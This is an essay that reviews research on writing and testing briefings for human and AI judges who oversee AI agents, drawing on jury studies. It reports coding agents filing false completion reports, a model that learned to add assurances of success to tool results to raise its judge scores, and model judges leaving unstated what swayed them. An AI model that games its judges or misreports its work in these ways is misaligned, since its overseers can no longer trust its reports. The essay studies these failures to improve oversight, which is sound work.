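Models can apparently ignore some things that influence people. Posner and Saran (*Judge AI*, 2026) gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The defendant was either remorseful and had worked for reconciliation, or was unrepentant and mocked the court. The judges also received a precedent for either upholding or reversing the conviction.

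When the earlier decision supported the conviction, GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs with the sympathetic defendant and 24 of 25 with the unsympathetic one. The federal judges upheld it in about 40 per cent of cases with the sympathetic defendant and in every case with the unsympathetic one. Law students behaved more like GPT-4o. Only a handful of federal judges saw each version, so their percentages are rough, but the effect of sympathy was statistically significant overall.

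*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) found a similar result for eight models that decided loan applications, grade appeals and medical priority. In one case, a loan applicant had a credit score of 672 when the minimum was 680. Adding a moving story about hardship, rather than a neutral passage of the same length, changed approval rates across all the cases by only 0.1 percentage points. Removing the instruction to ignore such stories made little difference. But most of the models complied when the prompt directly ordered them to approve the application regardless.

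These results are compatible with those on scores and notes. A sad story gives a judge no reason to think 672 is above 680, whereas an expert's note is a claim about the question the judge has to answer. Most of Chun and Elkins's cases also had clear numerical rules, so a story might have more influence where the judge has to use discretion. GPT-4o's resistance to sympathy does not necessarily make it a better judge. Posner and Saran point out that remorse might be relevant to what the defendant intended, and that people disagree about how strictly judges should follow precedent.

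### Do written reasons reveal the influence?

The federal judges never mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, although it affected their decisions. Model judges also tend to leave out what influenced them. Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models compare pairs of answers or stories and explain each choice. The researchers labelled one text in each pair as written in 2025 and the other in 1950, then swapped the labels.

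On factual questions, swapping the answers' date labels changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer by 30 percentage points, but the dates never appeared in its explanations. On stories, the swap changed Claude 3 Haiku's choices by 71 points, and the dates never appeared in its explanations either. The dates did appear in about half of Gemma 3's and Qwen3's explanations on factual questions, but the labels still influenced both models. A recent date may be a sensible reason to prefer a scientific explanation, but it is hard to see why it should make a story better.

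*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025), an earlier and smaller experiment by the same research group with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, found no mentions. Both studies asked for only a brief explanation, so the models had little room to list everything they had considered. In Brown and colleagues' database case, the judge wrote that it was deferring to the expert. Written reasons can therefore reveal an influence, but the lack of a mention is not evidence that there was none. Swapping or removing the information and comparing the verdicts is a much better test.

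### Is it better to remove information or warn about it?

Wistrich and colleagues recommend hiding inadmissible information from whoever decides the case. For example, a judge who oversees settlement talks should not also decide the facts if the talks fail. Kapetanovic and colleagues similarly advise leaving irrelevant scores and labels out of a model judge's prompt. Removing information that really is irrelevant does not make the judgment worse.

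A reviewer's note is a harder case because it may be right. Brown and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of when to remove one. Suppose a note contradicts the judge in 100 cases, and the judge would have been right in 80 of them without it. At the measured rates, an unguarded note would spoil about 14 correct verdicts and fix 6 wrong ones. The table shows the overall effect on the number of mistakes, and what would happen if the judge had been right in only 50 cases:

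| Judge right without the note | Show the note | Show it with a warning | Remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 | 8 more mistakes | 2 more mistakes | No change |
| 50 of 100 | 6 fewer mistakes | 3 or 4 fewer mistakes | No change |

On these figures, removing the note is best if the judge would be right in more than about 71 of 100 disagreements. Showing it with a warning is best between about 58 and 71, and showing it without a warning is best below that. This assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad and relies on results from one model. The notes also contained no evidence, and a real reviewer who explained where to find a fault would probably be more helpful.

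Removing information is easier with models than with people. If jurors have heard a confession they shouldn't have, a court can only remove it by starting again with a new jury, but a developer can delete a note and run the same model again. The developer has to know the information is there, though, and an earlier verdict can easily be missed in a long record of previous attempts.

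## How should a briefing for human and model judges be written and tested?

A briefing should state one clear question, the burden and standard of proof, what makes evidence strong or weak, and what follows from each verdict. Its author should then test it on cases with known answers, because several instructions that looked sensible have failed with jurors and with models. Jury research helps with the wording and the testing, but overseers and jurors do different jobs.

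### How do overseers differ from jurors?

A juror usually decides one case and never learns whether the verdict was right. An overseer may judge thousands of items, and a developer can include some with known answers, count the overseer's mistakes and give feedback. It is unclear how much the feedback helps, because every judge in Michael and colleagues' 2023 debate experiment received it.

A briefing also isn't subject to appeal, so developers can replace a confusing sentence as soon as they find it in testing. With a model judge, they can also run the same case again, ask each question in a new conversation, or remove a piece of information and start over.

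Unlike a jury's verdict, an overseer's criticism may go back to the system that did the work, so a badly informed overseer can make the work worse as well as misjudge it. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a model revise its answers in response to a judge's comments. The original answers met 84 per cent of the requirements in the instructions, but the revised answers met only 70 per cent when the judge could not see those instructions. The figure was 87 per cent when the model was simply told to revise its answers, and 90 per cent when it was given an accurate list of the failures.

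Developers sometimes train or adjust a system to score well with a particular judge. A lawyer also tries to please a jury, but cannot test thousands of variations on the same jurors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that detected a judge's response to certain keywords and copied the wording instead of becoming more precise. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, cite a model that learned to add assurances of success to the tool results it was simulating. Its scores from a judge rose, but its accuracy did not. A system could exploit any loose phrase in a briefing in the same way.

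### What could a short briefing look like?

An overseer may have to decide whether an AI agent's report of a completed job is true. Yang and colleagues checked 435 such reports from real software projects against records of the work, and 37 per cent contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or did not support. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done". The report was false because the agent had uploaded the code to the wrong place, so the change that the user wanted to update did not yet include it.

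The table gives a sample briefing for a human overseer and shows whether jury studies or model studies support each part. Nobody has tested the briefing as a whole.

| Part | Wording | Supported by |
|---|---|---|
| Question | An AI agent has reported that it finished a job. Decide whether the report is true. Do not judge how good the work is. | Neither |
| Materials | Use the original request and the record of what the agent did. The agent's own account of its success is not evidence. | Model studies |
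| Steps | For each claim, find the record that bears on it and quote it. Check that it concerns the same file, version and conditions as the claim. | Both |
| Burden | If the records do not settle whether a claim is true, treat it as unproved. | Neither |
| Standard | Accept the report only if you are more than 95 per cent sure that every claim in it is true. Accepting a false report is about 20 times as bad as rejecting a true one. | Both |
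| Doubtful evidence | A passing test proves only what it tested. A plugin that starts in an imitation of the main program may still fail in the real one. If the record shows it starting in the real program, you can rely on that. You can also rely on the normal effects of a command that succeeded. | Both |
| Verdicts | Choose "true" if the report meets the standard, "false" if a record contradicts a claim, and "not established" otherwise. "False" and "not established" both send the job back to the agent. | Both |

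### What supports each part, and how would a model's version differ?

The question separates the truth of the report from the quality of the work. Yang and colleagues recommend scoring the two separately, since an agent can describe a failed job honestly or a successful one inaccurately. No experiment appears to have tested whether separate scoring improves verdicts. A developer can ask a model about quality in a separate conversation, so that good work does not make a false report look better. Jury studies, including those by Elwork and colleagues in 1982 and Randall in 2019, support the use of short, active sentences. Plain wording had mixed effects on a model in *LegalBench* (2023).

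Support for the choice of materials comes from Kumar and colleagues, who measured judges' balanced accuracy on one set of claims. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound ones it passes, so guessing would score 0.5. The best judge without the source documents scored 0.587, while the worst judge with them scored 0.775, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

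In another test, a judge given only the most relevant 11 per cent of the source found 98 per cent as many errors as with all of it. A plausible but wrong document raised false alarms from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. The briefing for a model judge should therefore include the request and the parts of the record relevant to each claim. People can have the whole record and search it themselves.

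If the agent writes the record, it can leave things out. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) recommends checking a log for completeness against another record that the agent does not write. Experiments by Wistrich and colleagues in 2005 and Kapetanovic and colleagues in 2026 suggest that both versions should leave out earlier reviewers' verdicts.

The 2020 study of real juries by Spivak and colleagues supports breaking the task into steps. The evidence for models comes from a detector that Yang and colleagues built around the kinds of false claim they had found. It caught 87 per cent of the false or unsupported claims, compared with 60 per cent when the same model was simply asked to find any unfaithful claims. The detector also raised fewer false alarms, but it differed from the simple prompt in several ways, so its specific questions may not explain all of the improvement.

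Some evidence also supports asking judges for a quotation. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and required a judge to cite one for each complaint, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. Human judges can follow the steps on a form. For a model judge, a developer can put each claim in a separate conversation, since *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that assessing several items together can change the verdicts.

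Putting the burden of proof on the report is a choice about which mistake to risk when the evidence is inconclusive, and experiments can't settle that choice. *StructAgent* (2026) builds the same rule into an agent by having another component check the result when the agent says it has finished. In one spreadsheet task, this component rejected the agent's claim that it was done when it had filled in only 8 of 21 cities. This part of the briefing can be worded the same way for people and models.

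Kagehiro and Stanton's 1985 experiment supports giving people the standard as a number, and the 2026 experiment by Yamin, Kelly and colleagues supports giving some models either a number or the costs. The ratio of 20 to 1 is also the developer's choice. The standard applies to the whole report because small doubts add up. The reports in Yang and colleagues' test of the detector had nearly six checkable claims on average. If an overseer accepted six independent claims, each with a 95 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only 74 per cent.

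People tend to be overconfident, so a developer should tell human judges how often they are right when they report 95 per cent confidence. The briefing for a model should ask only for a probability and leave ordinary software to apply the threshold, because stating the harm from errors distorted small models' probabilities in the 2026 experiment by Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues.

The part on doubtful evidence gives an example of how a test can mislead, because the successful direction in *Evaluating witness testimony* also gave an example. Shah and colleagues' 2026 experiment supports specific warnings for models that have other evidence to check. The example comes from a real case in which an agent tested a plugin with an imitation of the main program and reported that it should start normally, but it froze when the user tried it.

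The last two sentences in that part tell overseers what they can trust, so that they don't doubt everything. Yang and colleagues' detector flagged an agent's claim that installing some software had created a certain file, because the agent had not checked that the file existed. The installation normally creates that file, and the people who labelled the claims had accepted this one. Nobody seems to have tested whether examples of good evidence prevent such excessive doubt, so both versions should include them, and their effect should be tested.

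A third verdict, such as "not established", needs a definition. Xu's 2026 experiment supports this for models. Jackson and colleagues' 2024 analysis of mock trials suggests that people may treat an undefined middle verdict as a compromise. Telling people that "not established" sends the job back should make them less likely to choose it as an easy way out, but this is untested. A model does not need to know the consequence, because software can send the job back.

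Human judges should read the briefing before the evidence and keep a copy beside them. Smith's 1991 experiment and Thomas's work on written directions support this. No comparable experiment shows where the criteria should go in a model's prompt.

### Can general advice or generated criteria improve a briefing?

Adding sensible general rules to a prompt can make it worse. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) tested two small models on three tasks, with 30 cases per task. For Qwen 2.5, adding the rules raised the number of correct results on a data-extraction task from 4 to 22, but lowered it from 26 to 9 on a task that required answers with citations. A developer who tested the rules only on data extraction would have thought they were a clear improvement. Llama 3 did slightly better on the citation task with the same rules. Neither model was acting as a judge, and larger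 models may be less affected.

Changing a briefing can also alter the kind of mistakes judges make without changing their accuracy. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark 600 answers to difficult exam questions, with the correct answers provided. Average accuracy was 96.5 per cent, and longer prompts hardly changed it. But wrongly accepted answers fell from 81 per cent of the mistakes with a minimal prompt to 52 per cent with a long one.

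At that accuracy, a judge makes about 21 mistakes in 600 verdicts. With the minimal prompt, about 17 would be wrong acceptances and 4 wrong rejections. With the long one, about 11 would be wrong acceptances and 10 wrong rejections. If a wrong acceptance is 20 times as bad as a wrong rejection, the weighted total is 17 × 20 + 4 = 344 for the minimal prompt and 11 × 20 + 10 = 230 for the long one. Vaugrante and Hagendorff recommend minimal prompts. That makes sense if the two mistakes are about equally bad, but not under the specimen briefing's standard. Their labels came mostly from majority votes among the same judges, so mistakes that nearly all the judges shared would not be counted.

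Developers can ask a model to write the criteria instead, but it often misses important ones. In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave judges 1,147 pairs of answers with criteria written either by a model or by people. Gemini 3 Pro chose the better answer 60 per cent of the time with its own criteria and 83 per cent with human ones. Generating more criteria or revising them repeatedly did not close the gap. The pairs were unusually difficult, and in many of them the worse answer was longer or looked more professional, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary work.

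One of their examples closely resembles a false completion report. A user asked for code to convert every possible database query from one language to another, which was not feasible. The human criteria required the answer to admit this. The model's criteria covered programming details, so they favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case over one that explained the limits. Even with good criteria, judges sometimes recognised that an answer had failed an essential requirement but chose it anyway for its better explanation.

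Other researchers have found similar problems with generated criteria. In *RubricRAG* (2026), scores based on generated criteria correlated at only 0.33 to 0.55 with scores based on human-written criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, warns that poor criteria can be worse than none and that different models generate different criteria.

Checking the criteria against examples appears to help. In *CDRRM*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model compare a better and a worse answer and write a few criteria based on what separated them. They kept the criteria only if a judge using them chose the better answer. They found that randomly removing one or two criteria from an existing set of training examples barely affected a judge's accuracy, which suggests that many of the criteria were redundant.

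In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) generate five sets of criteria and keep the set that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. Their system then looks for missing requirements and removes any criterion that the weak model meets clearly more often than the strong one. The resulting scores agreed with those from expert-written criteria 9 per cent more closely than scores from the best competing method. Selecting criteria this way could backfire in oversight, because a stronger model may also write more convincing false reports. It would be safer to select criteria by how well they separate honest reports from false ones.

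### How should someone test the briefing?

In the main test, overseers should apply the briefing to realistic cases. A developer can take real jobs and write two reports for each, one that keeps to the record and one that overstates it. For the plugin, the honest report would describe the test with the imitation program and say that the real one remains untested. The false report would say that the plugin now starts normally.

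Other pairs should keep the report the same but change the evidence. The claim that the plugin starts normally could rest on a test in the real program in one version and on a test in an imitation of it in the other. Overseers who have become suspicious of everything will reject the claim in both versions, while those who can weigh the evidence will accept it only when the test used the real program. Using the same briefing for both versions also deals with a problem in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, where the text of the criteria alone predicted judges' verdicts better than chance.

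Yang and colleagues suggest including a report that is too cautious, such as one that leaves out work the agent completed. Judges following the specimen briefing would call this report "true". If developers use the verdicts to train agents, the agents could learn to claim as little as possible. The briefing would then need another question about what the report leaves out.

Some overseers should judge the cases without the briefing, as one group did in Severance and Loftus's 1982 experiment, to show whether the briefing affects judgments. The test should also record overseers' answers at each step, because Gillies Goldsmith found in 2023 that two sets of questions could produce similar verdicts for different reasons.

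The results should give separate figures for the share of flawed reports that overseers accept (the false-acceptance rate) and the share of sound reports that they don't accept (the false-rejection rate). The judge that Zhu tested made few mistakes overall, but it accepted 10.4 per cent of missing items and rejected only 0.1 per cent of those present. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 mistakes, so rewriting should start with those five.

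These rates also show whether overseers meet the standard of proof. Suppose they catch 80 per cent of flawed reports and reject 10 per cent of sound ones. If 37 in every 100 reports are flawed, as in Yang and colleagues' sample, overseers will accept about 7 flawed reports and 57 sound ones. More than 11 per cent of the accepted reports will be flawed, but the standard calls for less than 5 per cent. To meet the standard with the same false-rejection rate, overseers would have to catch about 92 per cent of flawed reports.

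A developer should also try several wordings of the briefing. Zhu points out that running one prompt repeatedly measures only random variation, and that even three wordings give an imprecise estimate of how much the wording matters. With a model judge, the developer should still run the original wording twice, as Bellibatlu and colleagues did in their 2026 experiment, to see how many verdicts change by chance. The developer should assign wordings to human judges at random.

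### How many test cases are enough?

Suppose a developer tests two briefings on separate sets of 100 flawed reports, and overseers catch about 80 per cent with each. The standard error, which measures how much a rate varies by chance, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100) = 0.04 for each briefing and √(0.04² + 0.04²), or about 0.057, for the difference between them. A difference of up to about 11 percentage points (1.96 × 0.057) is therefore within the range that chance normally produces.

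The test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference only if that difference is at least about 16 points. The developer would need about 500 flawed reports per briefing to distinguish an observed difference of 5 points from chance. The test needs a similar number of sound reports to compare false rejections.

Using the same reports for both briefings can help a great deal, because some reports are easy to catch and others are hard with any briefing. Suppose the old briefing catches 80 of 100 flawed reports and the new one catches 88:

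| | New briefing catches it | New briefing misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Old briefing catches it | 78 | 2 |
| Old briefing misses it | 10 | 10 |

Only the 12 reports on which the results differ help show which briefing is better. If the briefings were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 2 would happen about 4 per cent of the time. If each briefing were tested on a separate set of reports, a gap at least as large as that between 80 and 88 per cent would happen by chance about 12 per cent of the time. Using the same reports for both briefings helps less when the results differ on more of them. If the new briefing caught 14 reports that the old one missed, and missed 6 that the old one caught, the totals would be the same, but the probability would again be about 12 per cent.

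A model can judge every report twice, once with each briefing, in separate conversations. A person would remember the report, so each briefing should go to a different group of people. The developer then needs enough people in each group that a few unusually good or careless ones do not determine the result.

### When should the briefing change?

The first revision is unlikely to be the best one. In the 1982 experiment by Elwork and colleagues, a second rewrite helped jurors almost as much as the first. But repeated revision can tailor a briefing to its test cases. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* reports that six rounds of changes to a model judge's prompt, tested on 54 expert-labelled software projects, did not solve its problems. An automatic process that used only ten of the projects learned to match those ten rather than human judgment in general. A developer should therefore reserve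 some cases for the final test and replace them before the next round.

A briefing may also need revision after people start using it. *PromptOps* (2026) describes a system that monitors a model judge and revises its prompt when needed. In trials of 500 turns, some versions of the system made smaller scoring errors than a fixed prompt and recovered after the researchers changed the pattern of scores. The trials did not test late or incorrect feedback, which would often occur if a false report went unnoticed for weeks.

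Changing the model judge requires a new test even if the briefing stays the same. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that the choice of model affected verdicts more than the length of the prompt or the amount of reasoning. Between two models with otherwise identical set-ups, the share of mistakes that were wrong acceptances differed by an average of 23 percentage points.
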